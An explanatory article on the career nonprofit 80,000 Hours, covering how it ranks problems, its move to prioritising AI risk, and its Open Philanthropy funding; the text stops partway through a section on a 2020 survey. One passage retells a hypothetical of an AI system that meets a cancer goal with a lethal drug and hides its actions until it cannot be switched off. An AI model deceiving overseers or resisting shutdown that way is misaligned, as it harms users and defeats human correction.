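# 80,000 Hours: its funding, its job board and its shift to advanced AI

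## What 80,000 Hours is and how its advice works

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit in London that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do as much good as possible. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it at Oxford in 2011. Its name is the rough number of hours in a working life, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. In *Why read this guide?*, the introduction to the 2026 edition of 80,000 Hours' career guide, Todd argues that someone who could use those hours 1% better would be justified in spending up to 800 of them, or 20 weeks of full-time work, on finding out how.

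The organisation is part of the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then act on the answer. 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016 and has put most of its effort into them since early 2025. It reports more than 50 staff and over 10 million readers. More than 3,000 people have told it that they changed their career plans significantly because of it and expect to do more good as a result. That last figure is based on what people believe about their own careers and does not measure how much good they have done.

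### Founding and intended reader

Todd was studying physics and philosophy and had landed a job in investment management when he went to a lunchtime seminar by the Oxford ethicist Toby Ord. Ord went through hundreds of studies on the cost of saving a life in different countries. Even the most expensive treatments in poor countries were cheaper than many everyday treatments in Britain, and the best, such as childhood vaccination, were hundreds of times cheaper again. Todd inferred that ten years at one of the most effective organisations in a field could achieve as much as 1,000 years at a typical one. He also wondered whether he could do even more good by going into finance and giving away enough to pay two charity workers, which effective altruists call earning to give.

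Through Ord he met MacAskill, then a doctoral student in philosophy who was asking the same questions. They presented their ideas in a lecture in February 2011. By Todd's account, five of the about 30 people who attended decided to change their plans completely, and several asked for an organisation. It began as a part-time project and was called High Impact Careers for about its first year, according to the *80,000 Hours* entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. It gained a full-time team in 2012. In 2015 it became one of the first nonprofits to go through Y Combinator, the American startup accelerator.

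The intended reader is a talented graduate, roughly 20 to 40 years old, with real career options and enough security to make helping others a main goal. The stated age range has changed over time. In an earlier plan, 80,000 Hours reserved at least half of its effort for English speakers aged 20 to 35 who had perhaps a 5% or better chance of entering one of its priority careers. By May 2026, it gave the range as 18 to 45, with an emphasis on the United States and Britain. It aims its one-to-one advice and its list of top careers at unusually ambitious, high-performing people because it thinks a small team can achieve a lot by helping a few of them. It considers its core principles useful to anyone who puts impact first.

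### The programmes and the main funder

80,000 Hours describes six programmes in its review of 2023 to mid-2025:

- The website holds the career guide, profiles of global problems and reviews of career paths. Most of the written advice is there.
- The podcast consists of long interviews with people who work on those problems.
- Advisers hold free one-to-one calls with applicants whom they select, and introduce some of them to people in the field.
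- The job board is a curated list of vacancies, about 5,000 a year, that staff think will either do good directly or prepare someone to do good later.
- Headhunting gives hiring managers lists of suitable candidates. It ran from 2018 to January 2021 and restarted in 2023 under the name "sourcing". Staff do not pitch the job or assess the candidates.
- The video programme, which launched in 2025, makes long films for YouTube about advanced AI and its risks.

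Philanthropy pays for all of this, and most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It started as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its staff worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. It chose the new name to signal that it now advises many donors. That change is real but partial so far. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports over $4 billion in giving with Tuna and Moskovitz, compared with somewhat over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 before the renaming.

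The grantmaker Coefficient Giving has also shaped 80,000 Hours' advice. It chooses causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and 80,000 Hours compares problems by nearly the same test. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, published by 80,000 Hours, credits Coefficient Giving with creating the framework, which 80,000 Hours staff then developed with researchers at Oxford. 80,000 Hours also names Coefficient Giving among the advisers it draws on when assessing particular problems. Agreement between the two organisations about what matters most is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

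### How it compares problems

A "problem area" is an issue that a career can help address, such as pandemics, factory farming, global health or the loss of human control over AI. 80,000 Hours thinks the choice of problem area may affect a career's impact more than anything else, so it compares problems before jobs.

The popular version, in 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, consists of three questions. How many people does the problem affect, how badly and for how long (scale)? How many people and how much money already go towards it (neglectedness)? How easy would it be to make progress (solvability)? The technical version turns these into quantities whose product is the thing a reader wants to know:

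good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The middle quantities cancel when the three terms are multiplied. The first term, scale, is the value of solving the whole problem. The second is solvability, which 80,000 Hours estimates by asking what fraction of the remaining problem would be solved by doubling the resources. The last, neglectedness, depends on the size of the field, since one more person is a 1% increase in a field of 100 and a 0.01% increase in a field of 10,000.

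The staff score each factor on a logarithmic scale, because problems differ by orders of magnitude, and add the scores. Two extra points mean ten times as much. For example, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on factory farming, so factory farming scores more than six points higher on neglectedness. A problem gets eight points for solvability if doubling the effort would solve all of it, and zero if doubling the effort would solve 0.01%.

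Judging a problem's scale depends on values. The published rubric gives the same 12 points for saving 100 million years of healthy life each year as for cutting the risk of human extinction by 0.1%, an equivalence nobody can measure. 80,000 Hours is longtermist, meaning it gives great weight to people who may live in the future, and it says that in practice the largest problems are those that matter most for them. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could use the same arithmetic and get a different ranking of problems.

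The staff acknowledge weaknesses in their scores, which imply that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others. They do not believe this, partly because an extreme score may be a mistake and partly because the future is hard to predict. They are reasonably confident that one problem is more pressing than another only when the scores differ by at least four points, a hundredfold difference. They also warn that narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of it. Anyone could exploit this by defining a favourite cause to include only its most promising parts.

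### A worked example

The choice of problem can matter more than the choice of job. In a hypothetical case, a graduate has an excellent job offer to work on problem A, where she would achieve five times as much as the average newcomer, and a poor one to work on problem B, where she would achieve half as much as the average.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| People already working on it | 10,000 | 100 |
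| Years of healthy life saved by solving it | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share that a doubling of the workforce would solve | 10% | 10% |
| Years saved per extra person, on average | 10 | 1,000 |
| Her output against that average | 5 times | half |
| Years she would save | 50 | 500 |

Doubling the workforce saves 100,000 years in either case, but 10,000 newcomers share the credit in A and only 100 do in B, so the poor job does ten times as much good as the excellent one.

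The result depends on the equal 10% in the third row. This assumes diminishing returns in which each doubling of effort produces about the same progress, however large the field already is. 80,000 Hours considers this logarithmic pattern the most plausible for broad problem areas, but allows that returns can increase when fewer than about 100 people work on something, which is roughly the case for B. If a doubling in B would solve only 1% of the problem, the two offers tie at 50 years each. At 0.1%, the job in A is ten times better.

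A large enough difference in ability can also reverse the answer. The staff think the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer, and a graduate who would have 100 times the average impact in A should stay there. The example supports looking hard at neglected problems, but not ignoring the job itself.

### How it compares jobs

80,000 Hours judges a job mainly by direct impact, career capital and personal fit, along with ordinary conditions such as pay and colleagues. Personal fit means how well a given person would do the work. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* treats fit as a multiplier on the job's average impact, and the staff say they would never recommend a high-impact job to someone who would be bad at it.

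Career capital is anything that puts a person in a better position to do good later. 80,000 Hours' *Career capital* divides it into skills, connections, credentials, character and "runway", the time someone could live without an income. Building career capital can mean having less impact right away. For example, a graduate might work at a nonprofit for two years, or spend those years at the consultancy Deloitte and then move to the nonprofit. Starting at Deloitte makes sense only if it leads to a significantly more senior post.

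The amount of time worth spending on training depends on how long a person will have to use it. In the guide's example, a person with five years left spends one of them on training and is 30% more productive for the other four, which yields 5.2 years' worth of work instead of 5. With four years left, the same training yields 3.9 instead of 4, so it isn't worthwhile. The advice therefore depends heavily on how fast readers expect AI to advance, since someone who expects everything to change within five years has less reason to prepare and more reason to start working. But the guide also tells readers not to be certain that the change will come soon.

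### Replaceability

Direct impact can overstate the difference a person makes, because someone else might have done the same work. Suppose a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned down the post, another surgeon would probably have taken it and saved many of the same patients. Her counterfactual impact, which compares what happened with what would have happened had she chosen differently, is therefore smaller than 100 lives. In its early days, 80,000 Hours emphasized this point and used it to argue for earning to give, on the grounds that few people give away 30% of their income, so a donor who does is hard to replace.

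80,000 Hours later thought that it had oversold the idea. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for having at times suggested that direct impact is typically close to zero. The argument shows only that true impact is less than it looks, and nobody knows by how much. An employer who loses the best candidate may leave the post empty or hire someone much worse at the work. When a candidate accepts, the runner-up is free to do something useful elsewhere. The organisation worried that its earlier message had put people off good jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

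In the same post, 80,000 Hours stopped using the argument as a partial defence of harmful work. That defence held that a worker's part in the damage does not count because someone else would do it if they refused the job. But half of a large harm is still a large harm, and most moral theories outside consequentialism (the view that only outcomes matter) also forbid harming a person who would have come to harm anyway. 80,000 Hours added that such work can damage a person's character and reputation or encourage others to follow. It advised readers to ask the employer what would happen if the job stayed unfilled or, failing that, to use more reliable questions about fit, career capital and the value of the organisation's work.

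### Working on AI safety and working at an AI company

These questions become awkward in AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep such systems from causing serious harm. People can do this work at universities, nonprofits, government bodies and frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies also employ many people to make the models more powerful or to sell them.

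Working at OpenAI and working on AI safety overlap but are not the same. The career guide describes Daniel Ziegler, a recent graduate who could code. He emailed Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, to ask how to enter the field, spent six weeks studying with a housemate, and became a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team. He was working on safety at a company competing to build advanced AI. Safety and commercial aims can conflict inside such a firm because, as Coefficient Giving points out, the rewards for more capable AI are immediate and go to the company, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on other people. A safety researcher there may reduce those risks, and may also help the company compete. The size of each effect depends on the post and on who would otherwise have filled it, which an outsider compiling a list of vacancies can rarely know.

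## How AI became the top recommendation, 2011 to 2024

In its early years, 80,000 Hours took a strong interest in earning to give. MacAskill's essay *To Save the World, Don't Get a Job at a Charity*, which recommended Wall Street instead, opens the career section of the *EA Handbook*, an early collection of the movement's writing. AI played little part in the advice. The careers Todd called promising in 80,000 Hours' *How to assess the impact of a career* (2013) were tech entrepreneurship, consulting, party politics, founding effective nonprofits and working in international organisations.

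By 2015 the staff thought some important problems were short of skilled people more than of money. They called these shortages "talent gaps", and 80,000 Hours (2016) counted technical research on AI safety among the most pressing. Michael Page was a lawyer on track to become a partner, and he gave most of his income to charity. After reading their post on talent gaps, he left to run the research division of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was then 80,000 Hours' parent charity. He guessed that without 80,000 Hours he would have had a 75% chance of still earning to give, and a 50% chance of doing so five years later.

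### The 2014 ranking

In *Which cause is most effective?* (January 2014), 80,000 Hours' staff scored eleven causes from 1 to 5 on importance, tractability and uncrowdedness, relative to the others. AI had no entry of its own but came under global catastrophic risks, alongside synthetic biology and distributed manufacturing, as a technology that might become dangerous later in the century. The staff described this as "an unusual view we take seriously".

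Global catastrophic risks came third. They scored 4 for importance, and 5 for uncrowdedness because the top foundations spent only 0.1% of their resources on them. They scored 2 for tractability because nobody knew which interventions would help, and some might backfire. For example, research into the dangers of synthetic biology could speed up the discovery of a dangerous use for it. The two causes ranked higher were research into priorities and the promotion of effective altruism, which 80,000 Hours and its parent charity themselves worked on. The staff pointed out this conflict of interest.

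The staff also worked out how the list would change for readers with other views. For readers who gave future generations less weight, the list might start with promoting effective altruism, factory farming and global health, and catastrophic risks would drop out of the top five. The same was true for readers who doubted that the future would be good and so saw less value in making sure there was one. The staff called the scores informed guesses and expected them to change significantly.

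### The case for future generations

In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd describes a progression from global health through factory farming, future generations and pandemics to AI. He was looking back about a decade later, so his account may make the steps seem tidier than they were.

The step that matters most for AI is longtermism. Todd asks the reader to imagine leaving broken glass in a forest. If a child cuts her foot on it in 100 years, the harm is just as bad as it would be today, so people who are not yet born count. There could be a million future generations if Earth stays habitable for another 100 million years, with one generation per century. They cannot vote or buy things, so governments and markets tend to neglect them.

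Most actions have no predictable effect on the distant future, so Todd proposes preventing catastrophes that would end civilisation for good. He compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse for someone who counts only the present generation, but far worse for a longtermist, because it also prevents future generations from existing. Effective altruists call such risks existential, and they include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

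Pandemics were already a strong candidate by this reasoning, and 80,000 Hours wrote about them in 2014. Todd says AI overtook them in 2016 because a neural network had mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected, and many researchers began to predict human-level AI within their lifetimes. These developments were a reason to expect powerful AI earlier, but much weaker evidence that it would be dangerous. The staff relied on theoretical arguments for the danger.

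### The AI profile, factor by factor

In 2016 the staff scored ten problem areas with a new quantitative framework. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, AI came out on top, at over a thousand times as promising as health in the developing world, which came last. Only AI, promoting effective altruism and prioritisation research were in the "recommended" group. (80,000 Hours now says that it has ranked both AI and pandemics as top issues since 2016, which fits this grouping better for AI than for pandemics.)

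Robert Wiblin, a staff member, set out the reasoning in the 2017 edition of the AI problem profile. He scored AI 15 out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability.

The scale score represents a 1–10% chance of a serious catastrophe caused by machine intelligence within 100 years. In the published rubric, 15 points correspond to a risk of about 3%, roughly the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Wiblin used a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists to support the possibility of human-level AI. Only 29 answered, and more than half of them saw a better than even chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person by 2050.

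Wiblin illustrated the danger with an invented case. A drug company lets an AI system design and test compounds, and gives it more freedom as people become less able to follow its work. The company then tells it to reduce the incidence of cancer. The system meets this goal with a drug that prevents cancer and sells widely, but also contains a toxin that kills its users years later, before they are old enough to develop the disease. Wiblin worried that almost any goal people had so far thought of would have a similar flaw, and that a capable system would hide what it was doing until nobody could switch it off.

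To assess neglectedness, he estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked on the problem, with funding of $9 million to $10 million a year. More than 100 times as much went into making AI more powerful. When 80,000 Hours revised the framework, it decided to count only resources that people devote to a problem on purpose, which excluded ordinary engineering that happens to make AI more reliable. A broader definition would have made the field look less neglected.

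Solvability was the most speculative factor. Wiblin guessed that doubling the effort would cut the risk by around 1%, and conceded that nobody knew how hard the problem was.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that guess. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people and its risk is 1%, the low end of the range. If doubling a budget of $10 million a year for a century cut that risk by a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%, it would save 800,000 lives on average. The extra spending would be $1 billion, or $1,250 per life, compared with about $3,000 for the best health charities in Todd's account. On these assumptions, AI safety could compete with global health even for someone who ignored everyone born after the catastrophe. If doubling the effort reduced the risk by only a thousandth, the cost would be $12,500 per life, far more than the health charities', though longtermists could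 still prefer AI because they also count future generations.

Wiblin listed several objections. The economist Robin Hanson expected machines to overtake people, but too gradually for any one machine to gain a decisive advantage. Holden Karnofsky, who later became one of the field's main funders, had argued in 2012 that AI could work as a passive tool instead of an agent, a view he has since changed significantly. Others thought it was too early for useful research. Wiblin replied that homeowners buy fire insurance without being certain of a fire. This is a reply to people who think the risk is small but real, but it is less persuasive to someone who doubts that research would reduce the risk, because insurance is only worth buying if it would pay out after a fire.

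The profile also drew on conversations, mostly with people who already worked on the problem, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They knew the subject best, but people who are unconvinced by the argument for working on a problem rarely make a career of it, so their agreement was to be expected.

### How later editions changed the figures

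Benjamin Hilton, in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, rewrote the profile for 80,000 Hours in 2022. His estimates differ from Wiblin's on every factor.

| | 2017 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over 100 years | 1–10% for a serious catastrophe | About 10% for an existential catastrophe |
| Money spent on reducing it | $9–10 million a year | About $50 million in 2020 |
| People working on it directly | Fewer than 100 | About 300 |
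| Prospects of progress | Doubling the effort cuts the risk by about 1% | "Moderately tractable" |

The risk estimate rose even though the event it described had narrowed from a serious catastrophe to an existential one. *Public explainer on AI as an existential risk* quotes an older edition that gave "something like 10%" for a "severe, even existential" catastrophe, which covers both. Hilton called his own figure an overall guess based on other people's estimates. He said some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others far above 50%, and that he was open to either being right.

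Under the old scoring rules, these changes nearly cancel out. The fivefold rise in spending lowers the neglectedness score by about 1.4 points, while raising the risk from 3% to 10% adds one point for scale. Unless progress had also become easier, an extra person would have been worth slightly less in 2022 than in 2017. AI had been so far ahead that this would hardly have affected the ranking.

The count of 300 people working directly on reducing existential risk from AI was rough too, with a 90% confidence interval from about 100 to about 1,500. A reader asked how the number could be so low after AI risk had spent most of a decade at the top of the movement's agenda. Someone replied that this was partly because of a strict definition, which excluded people still in training and anyone working on AI risk indirectly, including Hilton himself. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing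 existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised the estimate to 400 full-time equivalents.

The explanation of the danger has also changed. In 2017 Wiblin wrote that a machine would do exactly and literally what people had programmed it to do, so it would have the wrong goal if they failed to state the goal correctly. In his later account, Todd says that developers of modern systems cannot program in the behaviour they want and can only adjust a model until it appears to behave well. The model may therefore end up with the wrong goals even if developers state the right ones.

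### From a ranking to a reader's career

80,000 Hours had several ways of turning the ranking into applications and introductions, some of which were older than the ranking.

In 2015, 80,000 Hours published a career review of AI safety research, which had over 8,000 views by the end of 2016. Through a form on the website, the staff then found about 50 people with a suitable background who wanted to enter the field. They wrote a guide for them, gave them individual advice, set up an online group and found a machine learning researcher, David Krueger, to advise them. By 80,000 Hours' count, one of them had taken a job at a leading company working on general AI and another at a research centre in Cambridge. In 2016 the staff also gave 48 workshops on general career choice to more than 2,000 people, mostly at top universities. The workshops included a pitch for the top problem areas.

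The *80000 Hours Starter Guide* (2022) introduces longtermism in its section on what it means to make a difference. In the next section, on global priorities, the list of pressing problems comes after the case for reducing existential risks and an article on why this could be the most important century. Readers who followed that order would learn why AI was at the top of the list before they reached it.

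Career advice followed the same priorities. In August 2018, 80,000 Hours' *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* listed ten "priority paths", the roles the staff most wanted people to fill. AI policy and strategy came first and AI safety research second. Earning to give came ninth, and only in the form of quantitative trading. No path was specific to global health or factory farming. The staff said that the priority paths were extremely competitive, and they also described five broader categories of career that should offer something to almost any graduate.

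The podcast was more varied. Only one of nine episodes that 80,000 Hours released over four months of 2018 had AI in its title, and the others covered subjects such as charity evaluation, prisons and nuclear weapons. The AI episode was an interview with the researcher Katja Grace on why expert opinion is a poor guide to AI's impact, a point that counts against the profile's reliance on a survey of experts. But the episodes planned for the next batch included Paul Christiano on his alignment research, and Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler on how to get jobs in AI safety. In 2022 the staff released a reading of Hilton's whole profile as an episode.

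One-to-one advice was scarcer, so the advisers' choice of applicants mattered more. 80,000 Hours wrote in an undated document that its in-person support was meant to find promising people and help them enter new paths. In 2020 the advisers received 909 applications and held 284 calls. In 2024 they received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls, about 14 for every 100 applications. These totals, from 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025, do not show how many of the rejected applicants wanted to work on problems other than AI.

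Headhunting started from the employer's vacancy. The first programme ran from 2018 until January 2021, when the staff paused it because early data suggested that it was less cost-effective than advising, and because they thought they were running too many programmes for a small team.

### Evidence of influence

80,000 Hours used to count "significant plan changes", which it collected through surveys on its website, at workshops and in its newsletter. Staff rated each one 0.1, 1 or 10 according to how much additional impact they expected it to have. Of the 32 changes rated 10 in 2015 and 2016, 16 were moves to effective altruist organisations and eight were by people who planned to give large sums. Four concerned AI: two people in safety research, one helping to build the field and one graduate student in machine learning. AI was at the top of the ranking but accounted for only an eighth of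 the changes rated 10, partly because a change of career can take several years. 80,000 Hours later claimed, in *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, to have helped more than 1,000 people shift towards the problem.

80,000 Hours reports that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey named it as an important factor in their getting involved in effective altruism, more than named any other factor. Asked what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact, 34% named 80,000 Hours, which ranked second to personal connections.

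These large shares make it hard to believe that 80,000 Hours was marginal to the movement. But the survey reached only people who had joined and stayed. If 590 of 1,000 respondents name 80,000 Hours, the figure is 59% whether a thousand or a million other readers looked at the site and left. The survey also doesn't measure how many of the 590 would have found effective altruism a year later through a friend or a book. It provides little evidence about AI in particular, because someone the site led to work on factory farming counts the same as someone it led to an AI lab.

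Ben Garfinkel's career is one example of 80,000 Hours' influence. He was about to graduate from Yale in 2016 with no firm plans when he met Wiblin at one of its events. Over dinner they discussed quantum cryptography, a field Garfinkel was considering. Wiblin later offered coaching, introduced him to a researcher at the Global Priorities Project and recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Garfinkel, who had been sceptical of AI risk, took an internship at the project, lived with Wiblin for a time and went on to research the politics of AI at Yale. In 2020 he appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast in an episode called *Scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*.

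Frances Ding, an undergraduate at Harvard, was planning to go to medical school. She credited 80,000 Hours with making her ask how much difference she would make as one of many almost identically trained doctors. After reading its material on AI safety and being coached at a conference in Boston, she decided to use her neurobiology background for AI safety and gained a place on a machine learning programme at Cambridge.

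80,000 Hours thought it very unlikely that Garfinkel would otherwise have been in those roles, though it acknowledged that someone else might have persuaded him later. Ding had already met effective altruists at Harvard. Neither case shows what would have happened without 80,000 Hours, and both come from a set that staff described as some of their highest-rated examples. A fair sample would also include people who took the advice and regretted it, failed to find a job in the field or would have made the same change anyway. The stories are good evidence that a conversation and an introduction can redirect a career, but poor evidence of how often this happened or whether the new career did more good.

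### The complaint about neutrality

Some people in effective altruism have complained that 80,000 Hours looked like a neutral guide to many causes while steering readers towards one. The complaint has some merit. In 2016 the organisation said it aimed to help end global poverty, factory farming, existential risks and other global challenges, as though these were equally pressing, although its own scores put AI a thousand times ahead of health in poor countries. A student who came for general career advice could leave with a new view of which problem mattered most. Chris Cundy, a Cambridge student who switched from physics to machine learning, found it important that the workshops treated work on catastrophic risks as entirely reasonable.

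The staff published the scores behind the ranking and offered a quiz in which readers could change the assumptions and see a different order. When 80,000 Hours released its list of priority paths in 2018, it explained that its views had changed a lot over time and that people's perceptions of its advice understandably took a while to catch up. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* points out that 80,000 Hours had been warning about catastrophic risks from AI since 2016, years before ChatGPT.

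The charge of concealment is therefore weak in the case of readers who opened the list of problems. It is stronger for people who arrived through a workshop or the general career guide. 80,000 Hours partly conceded this in its 2018 explanation, because if perceptions lagged behind, some readers were using the advice without knowing which problems the organisation most wanted them to work on.

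## Open Philanthropy's grants, paid advertising and the FTX collapse, 2017 to 2024

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to 80,000 Hours in 2017, the year after AI reached the top of the ranking. Open Philanthropy's public list has twelve entries for 80,000 Hours through the end of 2024, totaling $36.7 million. Three, worth $7.9 million, were for marketing. The rest were for general support, which a nonprofit can largely spend as it chooses.

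| Awarded | Purpose | Amount | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | General support | $1,125,000 | Part of the marketing money depended on results |
| February 2018 | General support | $510,000 | Matched other donors' gifts in 2017 |
| February 2019 | General support | $4,795,803 | Over two years |
| February 2020 | General support | $3,457,284 | A committee set the amount |
| May 2022 | General support | $1,250,000 | |
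| June 2022 | Marketing | $3,000,000 | |
| January 2023 | General support | $1,200,000 | |
| April 2023 | Marketing | $2,492,000 | |
| May 2023 | General support | $5,575,238 | £4,408,000 |
| October 2023 | General support | $4,250,000 | Two grants |
| October 2023 | Marketing | $2,400,000 | |
| October 2024 | General support | $6,600,000 | |

The October 2023 entries for $4.25 million and for $2.4 million in marketing support probably don't overlap. Open Philanthropy describes the $4.25 million as two grants, and the total would be $34.3 million if one of them were the marketing grant. But both were for general support and followed the general support of May 2023, whereas Open Philanthropy describes the $2.4 million as a successor to the marketing grant of April 2023. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)* refers to earlier support in December 2023, a month with no entry in the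 list. This is probably the October marketing grant under a later date.

### The first grant and its reservations

80,000 Hours planned to use the 2017 grant to hire about four junior staff, raise salaries by about 30% and expand its marketing. It had recently moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where comparable organisations paid more. The marketing budget was $125,000 for the first year and about $375,000 for the second, and Open Philanthropy would release the second year's money only if the first year's results were good.

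Open Philanthropy (2017) justified the grant by citing 80,000 Hours' good record of getting people to change their career plans. The evidence was the total score that 80,000 Hours staff had given to these changes, in points they called "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". They intended one point to be about as valuable as a Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. By November 2016 they had counted about 1,500 points since 2011, 900 of them in 2016, at an average cost of £472 each.

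Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, was fairly confident that at least half of the points were meaningful and valuable. If exactly half were, each valuable point cost £944. That would still be cheap for a real pledge, since someone who earns £30,000 and gives away a tenth of it gives that much in about four months. But the comparison holds only if, without 80,000 Hours, the person would not have given the money or made an equally useful career change.

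Open Philanthropy found some of 80,000 Hours' documents "salesy" and thought they claimed more impact than was reasonable. It thought 80,000 Hours had understated the role of other effective altruists, who had helped to bring about some of the changes or would probably have done so later. It also thought that many of the biggest successes came from personal networking, which would be hard to scale up. This last concern mattered for a grant meant partly for marketing, because advertisements can reach many more people but can't introduce them to the right researchers.

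Beckstead relied on several years of following 80,000 Hours, his knowledge of the movement, conversations with the chief executive and spot checks of documents 80,000 Hours supplied. Staff at 80,000 Hours reviewed the write-up before publication. The write-up has no section on personal relationships between the two organisations. Open Philanthropy also recorded forecasts, including a 66% chance that 80,000 Hours would claim at least 1,500 more points in 2017 and a 33% chance of at least 2,400. These forecasts were about what 80,000 Hours would report, so even a correct one would not show that the plan changes were worth the money.

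### The rule for 2018

Open Philanthropy announced in advance how it would set the next grant. It would recommend the smallest of three amounts:

- $1.25 million;
- whatever 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017; or
- whatever it needed to have $3.75 million in the bank.

Open Philanthropy expected other donors to give 80,000 Hours between $750,000 and $1.25 million in 2017. They gave $510,000, which Open Philanthropy matched. 80,000 Hours had raised about $1 million in the year to February 2017, so outside support had roughly halved. Open Philanthropy did not explain the fall. Some donors may have decided that a nonprofit with a large new funder no longer needed them, or some gifts may have arrived in a different month.

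When other donors' gifts are the smallest amount, the rule works like a matching offer. If they give an extra $100,000, Open Philanthropy adds another $100,000, and if they give $100,000 less, 80,000 Hours loses $200,000. Open Philanthropy's grant then makes up no more than half of the combined total, which limits dependence on one funder and gives weight to other donors' judgement. The drawback is that the largest funder cuts its grant when other support is already weak.

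The rule encouraged fundraising only until 80,000 Hours neared the limit on reserves. With $3.5 million in the bank, it would be due a grant of $250,000, and every further dollar it raised and saved would reduce that grant by a dollar.

### Larger grants and fewer other funders

Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2019)* lists a grant of $4,795,803 over two years, which is $2.4 million a year and nearly five times the 2018 amount, and mentions no link to other donors' gifts. In February 2020, halfway through that period, Open Philanthropy added $3,457,284. It wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that its Committee for Effective Altruism Support had set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Outsiders could check the 2018 amount against 80,000 Hours' accounts but had no similar way to check the committee's figure.

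Open Philanthropy made no new award in 2021. From 2022, it made separate grants for general support and marketing, and the amounts rose again. The five entries for 2023 total $15.9 million, up from $4.25 million for 2022.

Over the same years Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money for effective altruism's shared institutions. In a 2024 report, the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which studies causes and advises donors, added up the funding for "meta" work. Such work helps other people do good, for example through research into priorities, fundraising and career advice. CEARCH counted $109 million in 2021, $193 million in 2022 and $117 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy gave $299 million of the $419 million total, or 71%. Its true share was probably higher, because it also paid for much of the giving by EA Funds, one of the next largest funders. CEARCH left out money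 from FTX because the bankrupt company's administrators were trying to recover it.

Open Philanthropy awarded 80,000 Hours $20.2 million in those three years, about 7% of the $299 million. These awards rose in 2023, while total funding for the movement fell by more than a third.

Some earlier supporters had meanwhile stopped giving. One CEARCH interviewee wrote in a comment on the report that he and his wife had been among 80,000 Hours' largest donors from 2014 to 2018, but that he had not shortlisted it in recent years. He did not doubt its influence, but he disagreed with its emphasis on AI and thought it had drawn people away from better careers. He gave the hypothetical example of a woman who stops donating because 80,000 Hours has persuaded her that her career matters more, then can't get any of the jobs it recommends. He said he had met far more people like her recently than when he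 was a donor.

Arden Koehler, who works at 80,000 Hours, replied that it was reasonable to disagree with the organisation's priorities, and that the organisation might encourage some people to give up too much personal fit. A researcher on the EA Survey added figures from 2022. Among respondents whom 80,000 Hours had introduced to effective altruism, 28.6% gave global poverty the top rating, compared with 28.7% of all respondents. For animal welfare, the shares were 9.6% and 11.8%. These figures weaken the idea that 80,000 Hours brings in only people who care about AI. But they measure opinions, and the donor's complaint was about what people did with their careers.

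### How the funder described its purpose

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of its money, gave different reasons for the same grants. In May 2022, Open Philanthropy listed its $1.25 million grant as support for growing the community of people "focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support* describes the same grant as part of work to grow "the EA community". The descriptions of the April 2023 marketing grant differ in the same way. Open Philanthropy refers to catastrophic risks, while Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2023)* refers to effective altruism.

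The difference matters for judging whether the money was well spent. A funder of effective altruism as a whole would count a reader who goes to work on malaria as a success, while one concerned with global catastrophic risks would mostly count people who go into AI safety, pandemic prevention and similar fields.

The most likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy updated its labels before Good Ventures did. In 2017 Open Philanthropy described its first grant as one of a few to organisations that supported the effective altruism community, but its current list files that grant, like all the others, under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". The wording on its site today is therefore poor evidence of when its purpose changed. The team that made the grants was formerly called Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism), so it was interested in the long-term future before the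 label changed. By October 2023 the two accounts agreed, as Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (October 2023)* also refers to people focused on catastrophic risks.

### Open Philanthropy's survey of longtermists

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of whom worked on longtermist causes or wanted to. It hoped to learn what had drawn them to this work so it could make better grants. According to Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy, who wrote up the results, invitations went mostly to people its staff and their advisers knew and expected to do an unusual amount of good.

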